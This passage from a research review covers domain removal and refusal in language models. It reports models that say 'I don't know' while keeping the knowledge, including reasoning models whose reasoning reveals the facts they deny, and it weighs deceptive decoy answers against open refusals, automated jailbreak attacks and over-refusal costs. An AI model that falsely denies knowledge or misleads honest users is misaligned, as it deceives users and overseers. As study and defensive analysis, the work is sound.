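| Token removal | about twice the unfiltered rate | no notable increase |
| Loss masking | slightly below the unfiltered rate | few |
| Document filtering | only slightly more often than it refused general requests | many |

The model trained without any medical words learned to refuse medical questions better than the model trained with them. In a second version of the experiment, the models learned to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence. Token removal again did substantially better than no filtering, loss masking did about as well, and document filtering did slightly worse, though the document-filtered model refused fewer general requests than in the first version.

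Rathi and Radford suggest that the model with token removal had an easier task because it could refuse whenever a question contained words it had never trained on, without needing a concept of medicine. This might also explain why document filtering did badly. Only about 23% of the pages in their data contained no medical words, so the pages that survived document filtering still included many of them. A model trained on those pages had neither a good grasp of medicine nor a clear division between familiar and unfamiliar words. This matters because document filtering is the method O'Brien and colleagues used to limit what models learn about biological weapons.

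If the explanation is right, the model should be able to detect that a question is unfamiliar without being able to identify its subject. Rathi and Radford tested this by fitting probes to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. The probes did substantially worse on models trained with token filtering than on the unfiltered model. They conclude that filtering doesn't allow fine control over several removed domains. A model that has lost both virology and cybersecurity might learn to reply "I can't help with that" to the right questions without being able to name the restricted subject.

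So a model can learn to refuse a subject without knowing its facts, at least at this size. But this model was trained on many health questions, each followed by a refusal, so the experiment doesn't show that a filtered model would decline a domain it hadn't been trained to decline. The result is also a comparison with an unfiltered model, so it doesn't show that the filtered model refused often enough for a real product.

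The general requests were also easy to tell apart from medical ones. They covered all sorts of tasks, with medical questions removed, and did not concentrate on subjects close to medicine. Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine includes drugs but excludes psychiatry, so a question about taking ibuprofen with an antidepressant is partly inside the definition and partly outside it. Refusal is hardest to get right on questions like this.

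### The opposite result for toxic text

Earlier work on toxic language, such as insults and threats, supports the guard-and-weapon intuition. According to Rathi and Radford, Longpre et al. (2024) and Li et al. (2025) both found that models with less toxicity in their training data were worse at identifying toxic text, and that it was harder to get them to refuse toxic requests correctly.

Rathi and Radford argue that the findings are compatible. A model can recognise a question about leishmaniasis as unfamiliar from that one word, whereas toxic sentences mostly consist of ordinary words. A model trained on clean text has seen "people", "like", "you" and "disgusting" many times, but not in insults, so it has to understand the sentence to recognise it as toxic.

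This explanation is plausible, though nobody has tested it by filtering a toxic domain and a technical one in the same way. If it holds, how well a model recognises a removed domain will depend on the domain's vocabulary. Clinical medicine and much of virology should be fairly easy to recognise. Cybersecurity should be harder, because a program that attacks a computer uses the same commands as one that doesn't, and fraud or manipulation should be harder still. Even in medicine, a patient who asks whether "my heart pills" are safe with "something for a headache" uses only words that are still common in the filtered training data.

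### Training the signal into the model

A developer can deliberately create a trace of lost knowledge instead of relying on the loss to leave a usable one. Distinguishable Deletion, the method from Yang and colleagues, does this with the energy score. For a language model, the formula sums over the whole vocabulary, which gives one energy value for each token of the answer. Yang and colleagues interpret low energy as a sign that the model has a definite answer and high energy as a sign that it is picking words more or less at random.

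Distinguishable Deletion reports that the natural energy gap between forgotten and retained material is too inconsistent to rely on. This is to be expected, because ordinary training rewards a model only for its probabilities and doesn't directly control the level of the energy. For example, adding 8 to every logit lowers the energy by 8 but leaves every probability unchanged. Distinguishable Deletion adds that control in three steps.

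1. **Set two limits.** The original model's logits at each position are sorted from highest to lowest. The energy of the top half gives a limit for retained text, m_r, and the energy of the bottom half gives a limit for forgotten text, m_u.
2. **Train towards them.** The model keeps learning to predict retained text, with an added penalty:

   L_energy = Σ_forget max(m_u − E, 0)² + Σ_retain max(E − m_r, 0)²

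The penalty is zero once forgotten text has an energy above m_u and retained text has an energy below m_r. After the model writes an answer, the system averages the highest token energies in it. If that average is above the midpoint between m_u and m_r, the system replaces the answer with a prewritten refusal.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four words, with logits of 10, 8, 1 and 0. The top half has an energy of about −10.1 and the bottom half about −1.3, so the threshold is about −5.7. An answer with an energy of −9 goes to the user, and one with an energy of −2 is replaced with a refusal.

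Yang and colleagues tested this on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 20 authors to forget. On their combined measure of forgetting, retention and text quality, it scored 8.60, and the best of seven other unlearning methods scored 6.76. They also compared it with systems that leave the knowledge in place and only try to detect the forbidden questions:

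| Detection method | Forbidden questions detected | Detected under jailbreak attack |
|---|---|---|
| Examples placed in the prompt | 77.8% | 31.4% |
| Instruction to the model itself | 72.0% | 49.0% |
| Separate prompted filter | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Separate trained classifier | 96.8% | 95.6% |
| Distinguishable Deletion | 100% | 100% |

A perfect score is less surprising on TOFU than it would be elsewhere, because the forget set covers 20 fictional authors, nothing in the retain set depends on knowing about them, and the training covered the same authors as the test.

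WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, is closer to a real removed domain. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on it fell from 65% to 26% in biology and from 39% to 27% in cybersecurity, where guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 59% to 53%. The other methods reduced MMLU accuracy by at least as much, but six points is still a large loss of general knowledge. These figures measure how much the model forgot, not how often it refused the right questions, so they don't show whether the energy signal separates virology from neighbouring biology.

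The method still settles part of the dispute. The same training removes knowledge and teaches the model to flag the loss, so a model can do both. But the model flags prompts that resemble the forget set, which the developer had to supply, so the flag is closer to a trained response than to the model's own awareness of what it doesn't know.

### A separate classifier

Any developer who filters data already has the classifier that identified the domain. Rathi and Radford's classifier for whole documents had an F1 score of 0.94, which combines the share of target documents it catches with the share of its catches that are correct. Its base network has only 224 million parameters. A developer could use it, or a version retrained on short questions, to screen questions before they reach the chatbot, so the main model would not need to recognise the domain itself.

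*ICCU* (2026) describes a more elaborate filter that first checks whether a question belongs to a cluster of forbidden topics, then applies written rules to avoid refusing too many questions. The filter refused more than 93% of the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions in WMDP and fewer than 4% of the questions in MMLU.

Most questions that reach a chatbot have nothing to do with the removed domain. If 100 out of 10,000 questions were about it, a filter that refuses 93% of those and 4% of the rest would correctly refuse 93 questions and wrongly refuse 396, so about four in five refusals would be mistakes. The real rate of mistakes is probably lower, because MMLU includes questions on virology and computer security that such a filter arguably should refuse. Even so, a filter for everyday use needs a false-refusal rate well below 4%.

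For a company that runs its own service, a separate classifier is more dependable. The company can retrain it in days without changing the main model, and can attach an accurate message to each domain, which a model with token removal may be unable to do. If the weights are downloadable, a refusal trained into the model stays in place for people who use the model unmodified. Someone determined to remove the refusal probably can, but if the domain was removed successfully, the model's answers about it will be mostly wrong.

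### An experiment at frontier scale

Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and they warn that much larger models might learn a removed subject from the few examples the filter misses or from material in the prompt. A larger model could also be better at inferring a question's subject from the words around the unfamiliar terms. These effects oppose each other, so we can't predict a frontier model's behaviour from the small models' results.

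A developer could test this by training four versions of one large model: one unfiltered, one with document filtering, one with token removal, and one with virology confined to a module that the developer then deletes, as in Roland and colleagues' method. Each version would then go through two separate runs of refusal training. In one run, the examples would include virology questions. In the other, they would teach the model to admit ignorance in general without mentioning viruses, and only this run would test whether the model can recognise a lost domain by itself.

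The test questions would need to be harder than Rathi and Radford's. Some should use technical terms, and others should ask about the same subject in everyday words, such as why people need a new flu jab every year. Another set should cover related fields that were not removed, such as immunology and cell biology. The developer would tune every version to refuse 1% of the questions from related fields, then compare how many virology questions each one refuses. A separate classifier, tuned in the same way, would serve as a benchmark. With 1,000 questions in each set, the margin of error would be two or three percentage points.

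If the filtered versions refuse the everyday questions as reliably as the unfiltered one does, a model doesn't need to know a subject to decline questions about it. If they reliably refuse only the questions with technical terms, they are reacting to unfamiliar words, and a developer who filters should keep the classifier and use it to recognise questions about the subject.

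## Does an abstention after removal reflect real ignorance?

It is fairly easy to train a model to say "I don't know" about virology, but much harder to establish whether that is true. Suppose a model has gone through unlearning and someone asks it how a virus enters a cell. The model may have lost the knowledge and say so. It may still have the knowledge but have learned to refuse, which Gu and colleagues call masked knowledge. Or it may have lost the knowledge without learning to admit it, and so make something up.

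### Nine unlearning methods and a follow-up question

Gu and colleagues ran the most direct test of which case applies. They used Zephyr-7B, an openly available chat model with 7 billion parameters, and repeated part of the work on an 8-billion-parameter model, which the paper calls Llama 3 in one place and Qwen3 in another. The knowledge to be removed was the biology part of WMDP. Their nine methods belong to three families:

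- Rejection-based methods train the model on forget-set questions paired with refusals. The one they tested is called IDK+AP.
- Feature-randomising methods scramble the model's internal activity on forget-set text. RMU pushes the activity at one layer towards a fixed random vector. BLUR is a variant designed to protect the retained material better, and ME+GD trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word.
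- Gradient-ascent methods run training in reverse, so that the text to be forgotten becomes less likely. They tested five, including the widely used NPO and a simpler version called SimNPO.

They first measured accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. They then posed about 1,200 questions in open form and calculated the rejection rate with a program that looked for phrases such as "I'm not confident". When they checked the program against GPT-4.1-mini's judgement of 4,000 replies, it had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the replies that weren't refusals, so a rejection rate of 1 or 2% is practically zero.

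After each refusal, they asked, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" and told the model to reply only yes or no. A "yes" or another refusal counted as maintaining the refusal. These are the results for Zephyr:

| Model | Declined at first | Declined both times | Share of refusals maintained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.85% | 1.53% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% | 14% |
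| ME+GD | 3.58% | 3.10% | 87% |
| BLUR | 8.76% | 6.64% | 76% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" tuning | 63.41% | 26.17% | 41% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% | 75% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31% | 63.00% | 98% |

Gu and colleagues developed ReVa themselves. Of the existing methods, they consider RMU the best overall because it removes the hazardous knowledge and does little other damage. But although the RMU model had lost most of its knowledge of hazardous biology, it still answered nearly every question on the subject, even when the prompt reminded it to decline if unsure.

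Further training on "I don't know" raised the rejection rate to 63%, but the model abandoned more than half of those refusals after one mild question. This suggests that the model had learned the phrase but not how to apply it consistently. It doesn't show that the model still had the knowledge, since a reply of "no" doesn't reveal any knowledge of biology.

The follow-up question can't distinguish a model that stands by its refusals from one that says "yes" to everything. Gu and colleagues also measured the agreement rate, which is how often a model says "yes" when asked whether its own earlier answer was reasonable. The rate was 88% before unlearning and 95% after BLUR and ReVa, so the 98% in the last row may partly reflect a readiness to say "yes". Wording half the follow-up questions so that "yes" would withdraw the refusal, as in "Do you know the answer after all?", would settle this.

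### Knowledge hidden behind a refusal

The results for IDK+AP, which trains a model to refuse without first removing anything, clearly show masked knowledge. The model was trained to respond that it didn't know answers it could still pick out of a list. On the 8-billion-parameter model, multiple-choice accuracy was 71.09% before this training and 70.70% after it. After training, the model declined 15% of the open questions but maintained only about a third of those refusals.

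A multiple-choice test detected the hidden knowledge here because it made the model choose a letter. The same test can't separate a model that admits its ignorance from one that invents answers, though, because both score close to chance:

| Case | Multiple-choice score | Reply to an open question |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance admitted | near chance | declines |
| Ignorance covered by invention | near chance | gives a made-up answer |
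| Knowledge hidden | high, unless the model hides it here too | declines |

The rejection rate has the opposite limitation. It shows whether a model declines or invents an answer, but not whether a model that declines has the answer. The two measures therefore have to be used together, and even then a model trained to hide its knowledge on multiple-choice tests too would look ignorant.

### Replacing "I don't know" with a remark about the weather

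As a remedy, Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" to the test as option E, a fifth choice, and gradient-ascent methods seemed to do extremely well. After NPO, the 8-billion-parameter model chose E for 71.01% of the questions.

They then kept option E but changed its text to an irrelevant sentence such as "I like the weather in California". The NPO model chose it for 71.12% of the questions. The SimNPO model chose option E 57.17% of the time before the change and 57.23% after. Before unlearning, the model chose "I don't know" 12.14% of the time and the irrelevant sentence only 2.36% of the time, so its choices at least depended on the option's text.

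When the extra option was placed at random among the five positions, NPO's rate of choosing it fell to 19% for "I don't know" and 18% for the irrelevant sentence, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The earlier result had therefore come from a preference for the last option.

The mathematics of gradient ascent helps explain this. The method increases the loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the text to be forgotten. As p approaches zero, the loss grows without limit, so the training has no natural stopping point. The model can also lower p by making any other token more likely, even an irrelevant one. Gu and colleagues found that these models put nearly all their probability on a few tokens. After NPO, Zephyr's correct answers on a test of general knowledge fell from 1,591 to 53. In a model this damaged, a WMDP score near chance is weak evidence of real ignorance.

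ReVa also did poorly on this test. Models treated with it declined more than 60% of the open-ended questions, but they chose "I don't know" on fewer than 10% of the multiple-choice ones, less often than random guessing would. What they had learned about declining did not carry over to the other question format.

### How ReVa produces refusals

ReVa changes what feature randomisation aims at. In place of RMU's random vector, it uses r, a vector that represents the act of admitting ignorance:

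L_ReVa = average over forget-set tokens of ‖M − c·r‖²

M is the model's activity at the chosen layer, and the constant c sets the strength of the push. To find r, Gu and colleagues wrote 20 questions that the model could not answer, such as how many neurons a particular John Smith from Springfield has in his brain. They gave these to the RMU-treated model with instructions to admit ignorance, recorded its activity just before each reply began, and averaged the 20 recordings.

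They then trained the model to reproduce that activity on hazardous biology, while a second term in the loss kept its processing of ordinary text stable. Layer 18 of Zephyr's 32 gave the best results. The training took about six minutes on two graphics processors, compared with three and a half hours for IDK+AP. The model's general knowledge barely changed.

ReVa works only after the earlier removal. When Gu and colleagues applied it at the same layer to a Zephyr model that had not undergone removal, the model declined only 2.43% of the questions and kept all its accuracy on WMDP. This is mild evidence that the refusals after RMU depend in some way on the lost knowledge. But the training pushes the model towards refusing on all forget-set text, whether or not it has lost the facts in that text. As with Distinguishable Deletion, the refusal is mainly a learned response to a subject.

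After ReVa, the model also still answers many questions it lacks the knowledge for. With RMU and ReVa applied, Zephyr scored 30.56% on the multiple-choice questions and declined 61% of the open-ended ones. If it was guessing on that 61%, with 25% accuracy, it must have got about 39% of the rest right to reach its overall score. Allowing for lucky guesses, it could answer roughly one in five of the questions it didn't decline without guessing. This is only an estimate because the figures come from two question formats, but most of the answers it gave were probably still made up.

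Refusals also became less common in longer conversations, with the rejection rate falling from 64% to 25% over five rounds of reworded questions. Gu and colleagues don't claim that ReVa protects against persistent questioning, and they did not test whether further training would restore the knowledge. All their experiments used one benchmark and small models, and they report ReVa's results only for Zephyr.

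### Reasoning models that work out the answer, then deny knowing it

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so masked knowledge can appear in that reasoning. *R-TOFU* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025) extends the benchmark of invented authors to such models by adding a written chain of reasoning to each of its 4,000 questions. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on this data, then tried to make it forget some of the invented authors. They scored the forgetting from 0 to 1, separately for the final answers and the reasoning.

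Training the model to say "I don't know" in its final answer gave the largest gap between the answer and reasoning scores. With two authors to forget, the scores were 0.92 for the answers and 0.08 for the reasoning. The model's reasoning went through an author's details almost as before, but its final answer was "I don't know." With ten authors, the scores were 0.77 and 0.004.

This version of the training didn't target the model's reasoning, so the result isn't surprising. It is still a warning to developers who show users only the final answer, because anyone who can read the reasoning can see the removed facts.

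Yoon and colleagues also trained the model on reasoning that sounds natural, gradually becomes unsure and ends without an answer. With two authors to forget, this scored 0.68 for the answers and 0.53 for the reasoning, but it somewhat reduced the model's general ability. It was much less effective with 20 authors, scoring 0.39 and 0.18.

Hesitant reasoning is weak evidence of ignorance, however, because the developer trained the model to write that too. In another test, Yoon and colleagues trained a model to refuse in both its reasoning and its answer. After four passes through the data, the model seemed to have forgotten everything. But when they made it answer without reasoning first, it produced much of the material it had seemed to forget. They tested only one model, and its training used reasoning written by GPT-4o, so real reasoning models may differ in how much they reveal.

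### Attention shifting

Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, tried to stop the model from using the words that lead to a forgotten fact, rather than telling it to say "I don't know". When a language model predicts a word, it gives each earlier word a weight, called attention, that determines how much that word affects the prediction. Their method, attention shifting, lowers the weights of the words that matter most to that fact.

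To find the important words, the method hides each word in turn and measures how much the model's uncertainty changes. It then multiplies the attention on the important words by 1 − λ and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose the important words have 0.6 of the attention, the others have 0.4, and λ is 0.9. The important words' weight drops to 0.06, and rescaling brings it to about 0.13. A small set of added parameters is trained to reproduce these new weights. On retained text, the training instead strengthens attention to the important words.

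Tan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that was supposed to forget five fictional authors. GPT-4 judged the replies and found that none repeated the facts to be forgotten or made up new ones. When the researchers reworded the questions or added noise, the model made something up in 5 to 7% of its replies. Accuracy on general knowledge fell by 0.03.

A reply can avoid inventing facts and still be dishonest, though. When asked where the author Evelyn Desmet was born, the model replied "Nobody knows". The original answer was Brussels, so the reply makes a false claim about the world, and a user could reasonably conclude from it that there was no point in looking further. "I don't know" would have been a true statement about the model. Another reply gave no date but trailed off after "Jaime was born on".

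The method scored 0.17 for forget quality, while a rival that made up an answer, confidently giving Desmet's birthplace as London, scored 0.89. The higher score for the invented answer is what we would expect when the standard is a retrained model.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method suppresses a behaviour and may not erase the underlying knowledge. Traces could remain in the model, and further training on the deleted text can bring the facts back. The absence of invented answers therefore doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or only masked, and neither does a refusal.

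### Do ordinary models refuse what they don't know?

If ordinary models can't accurately report gaps in their knowledge, a model with a removed domain is unlikely to do so either. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how closely refusals match errors in 16 models. Their score, the Refusal Index, is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting the question wrong. A score of 1 means the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

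Estimating both probabilities for every question would take many repeated runs, so Pan and colleagues ask the questions only twice. The model may decline questions the first time but must answer those questions the second time. They count how often refusals coincide with errors and use a statistical model to convert the counts into a correlation.

Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 questions and would get 50 of the 100 wrong if made to answer them all. If it would get 25 of the refused questions wrong, its refusals are no better than random and the index is 0. The index rises to about 0.46 with 33 and about 0.8 with 40. On questions about facts from Wikipedia, five models averaged 0.48, so their refusals were better than random, but they still answered many questions wrongly and refused many they would have answered correctly.

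Prompting models to be more cautious made them refuse more often but barely made their refusals more accurate. Across four prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution, the refusal rates of five models varied by an average of 39% around their means, while the Refusal Index varied by only 9%. Models' accuracy explained only about a quarter of the differences in how well they refused. The company that made the model was a better predictor, and Claude models scored highest. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

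Some of the questions came with a passage of text. The average index was 0.32 when the passage didn't contain the answer and 0.24 when it contained contradictory information. Pan and colleagues suggest that a model needs at least some relevant information to refuse well. If the same is true of what a model learns in training, its refusals will be least reliable in a domain that the developer has removed thoroughly. That would be a reason to train the model to recognise the subject, as the last section described.

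### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the way developers score models encourages guessing. On most tests, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it. Of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know".

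This puts a model with a removed domain at a disadvantage. On 200 four-option virology questions, a model that guesses scores about 50 points, while one that abstains scores zero. A developer who removes virology and then tunes the model for high scores on such tests would be training it to guess again.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each error. If t is 0.9, an error loses 9 points. A correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, so an abstention scores 1 point less than a correct answer and an error scores 10 points less. These differences match the penalties in the earlier example of Chow's rule, so they give the same threshold of 0.9.

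Better scoring helps only if the model's confidence is lower on answers that are more likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues reproduce evidence that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which developers reward preferred answers, and less so afterwards. At least in GPT-4, then, confidence was a usable signal before that stage weakened it.

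Some errors are hard to prevent through abstention because the model is confident in them. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls a false answer a delusion if the model's confidence in it exceeds its average confidence in its correct answers. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters got 28.8% of a set of trivia questions wrong, and between 20% and 69% of those errors were delusions, depending on how confidence was measured. The range is too wide for the exact share to mean much, but the share was sizeable under every measure. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model made fewer errors overall, but at least as large a share of them were delusions.

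Xu and colleagues then trained models to answer "I don't know" in place of their wrong answers. The models learned to abstain on ordinary errors more readily than on delusions. When asked to reconsider, they also kept their delusions more often than their ordinary errors. This is partly expected, since delusions are by definition the wrong answers a model is most confident about. Still, general training in admitting ignorance works least well on the errors most likely to mislead a user.

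One of their experiments suggests why removing a domain could produce such errors. They trained a model on facts about fictional entities and found that each delusion had an average of 27 similar training questions with the same answer. Removing the very similar examples reduced delusions from 0.7% of all answers to 0.1%. A model with virology removed would still retain much related biology, and a question about a virus may closely resemble one about a bacterium. The model could then give the bacterium's answer to the virus question with full confidence, much as the image classifier labelled automobiles as trucks.

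Giving the Llama model 20 relevant passages with each trivia question reduced its delusions from 7.3% to 2.6% of all answers. This is useful for ordinary gaps in knowledge, but in a removed domain it would restore what the developer removed.

### "Cannot" and "may not" inside a model

A model's internal activity might show why it refused, even when its reply can't. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals from ignorance with refusals for safety reasons, using 213 sets of four closely matched questions. One question in a set might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and another for the number of a real private individual. The other two are similar questions that a model should answer normally.

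For each type of refusal, they subtracted the model's average activity on the answerable questions from its average activity on the refused ones, which gave a direction in the model's internal space. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. In six models from three families, each model's highest similarity at any layer was between 0.70 and 0.79, so the two types of refusal share much of the same internal processing.

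Safety refusals and knowledge refusals overlap unevenly. A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals also classified 80 to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly, but one trained on knowledge refusals classified 58 to 63% of the safety cases correctly, where chance is 50%. The reasons for refusing separated clearly only in the last few layers. In those layers, the direction shared by both types was associated with words such as "sorry", while the difference between them was associated with words about availability on one side and words such as "illegal" and "privacy" on the other. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first selects refusal and then the reason for it.

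This raises a doubt about ReVa, which copies the activity of an ignorant model at layer 18 of 32, well before the last few layers. If Zephyr works like the models in this experiment, the copied vector may mostly represent refusing in general rather than not knowing. The model could then say "I don't know" because it has learned to refuse that way.

The separation in the last layers might eventually help an inspector tell real ignorance from a prohibition worded as "I don't know". But no domain had been removed from any of these models, and the knowledge questions were about things that don't exist or that nobody could verify. Son and colleagues also kept only the sets on which all six models behaved as intended, which leaves out the ambiguous cases. An inspector would need to know what the signal looks like in a model that has lost knowledge and in one that has learned to deny having it.

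### How to test whether an abstention is calibrated

The best available measurement is Pan and colleagues' two-pass test, applied to questions from the removed domain. The tester lets the model decline questions, then makes it answer the ones it declined, and compares the two results for each question. Gu and colleagues measured refusals and accuracy in different formats and reported only totals, so their figures don't show whether the models declined the questions they would have got wrong.

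Suppose a model declines 600 of 1,000 four-option virology questions and is then forced to answer them. If it gets about 150 right, it is guessing, and its abstentions reflected real ignorance. If it gets 420 right, its abstentions concealed knowledge it still had. The 400 questions it originally answered should be checked too, because if it got only 100 of them right, it was also guessing on those and should have declined them.

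A test of calibration needs easy and hard questions from the same domain, because partial removal often leaves the model able to answer the easy ones. If the tester mixes virology with history, a model can get a high Refusal Index by declining anything that mentions a virus. That shows that it can detect the subject, but not that its refusals match the virology questions it would get wrong. If the model gets every question in the domain wrong, there are no differences in error for the refusals to track, and the tester can only check that it declines every time.

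A model with masked knowledge might also give wrong answers in the second pass, so the tester needs a check that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Retraining could provide one, since Marosi and Antal's chess models recovered an apparently unlearned skill within a dozen steps of ordinary training. For virology, the tester could briefly retrain the model on half of the removed facts and test it on the other half. The tester would do the same with a control model that was never trained on virology, to measure how much of the second half a model can infer from the first. If the unlearned model does much better than the control on the second half, it had kept those facts, and its "I don't know" was false.

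## Which response does more to limit misuse, and at whose cost?

A false "I don't know" is dishonest, but it can prevent misuse because it withholds the answer. How much it prevents depends on what someone with bad intent does next. An open refusal or disclosed redirection shows them where the boundary lies. Undisclosed redirection hides the boundary and may waste their effort, but it also misleads every honest user who receives it.

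No response can target only people with bad intent. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) points out that identical wording can't reveal whether two users have different intentions, so a filter that checks only the request has to treat a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker alike.

### A case with 100 malicious requests

Suppose a filter flags 100,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious and 99,900 come from students, doctors, engineers and other honest users. The developer now refuses them all openly and is considering hidden substitutes instead. If the filter stays the same, the change is worthwhile only if:

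100 × G > 99,900 × d

Compared with an open refusal, a substitute prevents extra harm G per malicious request and does extra harm d to each honest user it misleads. Dividing by 100 gives G > 999 × d, so the substitute has to prevent more than 999 times as much harm per malicious request as it does to each of those honest users.

G includes only what deception adds beyond a refusal, such as the weeks an attacker loses on a dead end or a successful rewording the attacker never finds. It doesn't include the whole harm of a dangerous answer, because a refusal withholds that answer too.

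Still, some dangers could justify the substitute. If each misled user loses a day of work, it has to prevent harm worth 999 days of work per malicious request, and even a tiny reduction in the chance of an epidemic might be worth more than that. The substitute is much harder to justify if the honest user is a patient on warfarin who has just read that ibuprofen is safe. The 999 figure depends on how many of the 100,000 flagged requests are malicious. It falls to 99 if 1,000 are malicious and rises to 9,999 if 10 are.

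A hand-over fits into the same calculation. In the earlier example with a low penalty for errors, an error cost 2, a refusal 1 and a hand-over 0.6 on average. If the substitute is always wrong and honest users always believe it, the totals are:

| Response | Loss per honest user | Loss for all 99,900 | Effect on misuse needed to match open refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | 1 | 99,900 | none |
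| Disclosed hand-over | 0.6 | 59,940 | may add up to 400 units of harm per malicious request |
| Hidden substitute | 2 | 199,800 | must prevent 999 more units per malicious request |

Handing the question to a weaker model may add no harm. If that model is already on sale with the same safeguards, a misuser could have asked it directly and gains nothing from being sent there. The hand-over is then as safe as a refusal, and it is better for honest users if the weaker model can answer their questions well enough.

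### Changing the assumptions

The calculation assumes that a hidden filter flags as many honest users as a visible one. Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, make the same assumption, since one detector can trigger either response. But a hidden filter might be narrower, which was Anthropic's reason for hiding one of Fable 5's safeguards. Let n be the number of honest users that the hidden filter flags. Using the losses in the table, hidden substitution is better if:

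100 × G > 2n − 99,900

The calculation also assumes that every misuser believes the substitute. Someone who checks it against another source and finds that it is false is roughly where a refusal would have left them. If only one misuser in ten is fooled, the substitute has to prevent ten times as much harm in each case where it works. These are the resulting thresholds:

| Honest users flagged by the hidden filter | Threshold if all misusers are fooled | Threshold if one in ten is fooled |
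|---|---|---|
| 99,900 | 999 | 9,990 |
| 75,000 | 501 | 5,010 |
| 60,000 | 201 | 2,010 |
| 49,950 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the hidden filter flags half as many honest users as open refusal does but harms each of them twice as much, so the total harm to honest users is the same. Any misuse the filter prevents is then a net benefit. If each error does ten times as much harm as an open refusal, the filter has to flag only a tenth as many honest users for the totals to match.

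This is a serious argument for concealment, but it depends on the narrower filter still catching all 100 malicious requests. It also adds up different people's losses. Concealment spares many users a small annoyance, while a smaller number suffer a larger harm without knowing it.

### What an attacker learns from a refusal

The case for hiding a boundary is clearest when the attack is automated. Some attackers use one model to write thousands of requests and another, the judge, to pick out the replies that look successful. The judge can easily recognise a refusal, so the program knows to try something else after each one. Soosahabi and Namsani show that if a filter misses even a small share of harmful replies, the attacker's chance of success approaches certainty as the number of attempts grows.

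If a filter misses 4% of harmful replies, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success. About four harmful replies get through on average, and they are easy to spot because the other 96 are refusals. If the service sends harmless decoys instead of refusals, and the attacker's judge mistakes 80% of them for successes, the attacker has about 81 promising replies, of which only four are real. Checking one of them gives about a 5% chance of finding a real one, but checking twenty raises that to roughly two in three, so the protection depends on replies being hard to check. Soosahabi and Namsani exclude cases where the attacker can easily verify every attempt, such as by testing whether a stolen key works.

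They also tested decoys against existing attack programs, with 50 harmful goals per program and two small target models. Two of the programs succeeded on 10 to 20% of the goals when the defence refused, and on 0 to 2% when it sent decoys. Many runs ended early because the program wrongly recorded a success.

Similar proposals include *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025), which uses fake successes, and *HoneyTrap* (2026), which also delays replies and makes them vague. The first paper acknowledges that putting decoys in every response would disrupt normal users.

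A service could limit this harm by sending decoys only after it detects repeated probing, as Soosahabi and Namsani suggest. If 900 honest users and 100 misusers reach that point, the decoys have to prevent only nine times as much harm per misuser as they cause per honest user to break even. However, a biologist asking many related questions might look much like an attacker and be among those 900.

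In September 2026, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues reported in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* that refusals by unlearned models can also reveal what the models were meant to forget. This matters most for private facts, though knowing exactly what a filter covers may help an attacker even when the removed subject is public knowledge.

### How readily people believe wrong answers

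The harm to honest users depends on how often they believe the substitute. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor. The advisor was a language model in most conditions, and for some participants it always argued for the wrong answer.

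Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation became more careful. The model that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for the model that was always right. Among participants who didn't get this feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject usually gets no such feedback, or gets it too late.

People were also poor at working out why the model was wrong. After the first experiment, participants rated the likelihood that the consistently wrong model had made mistakes at 5.7 out of 7 on average, and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. An honest user who receives a deliberate substitute will probably be just as unsure.

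These results may overstate the danger of an ordinary substitute answer, because the model had instructions to be as persuasive as possible. Conversations were substantially more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer. But a substitute not written to persuade would also fool fewer misusers.

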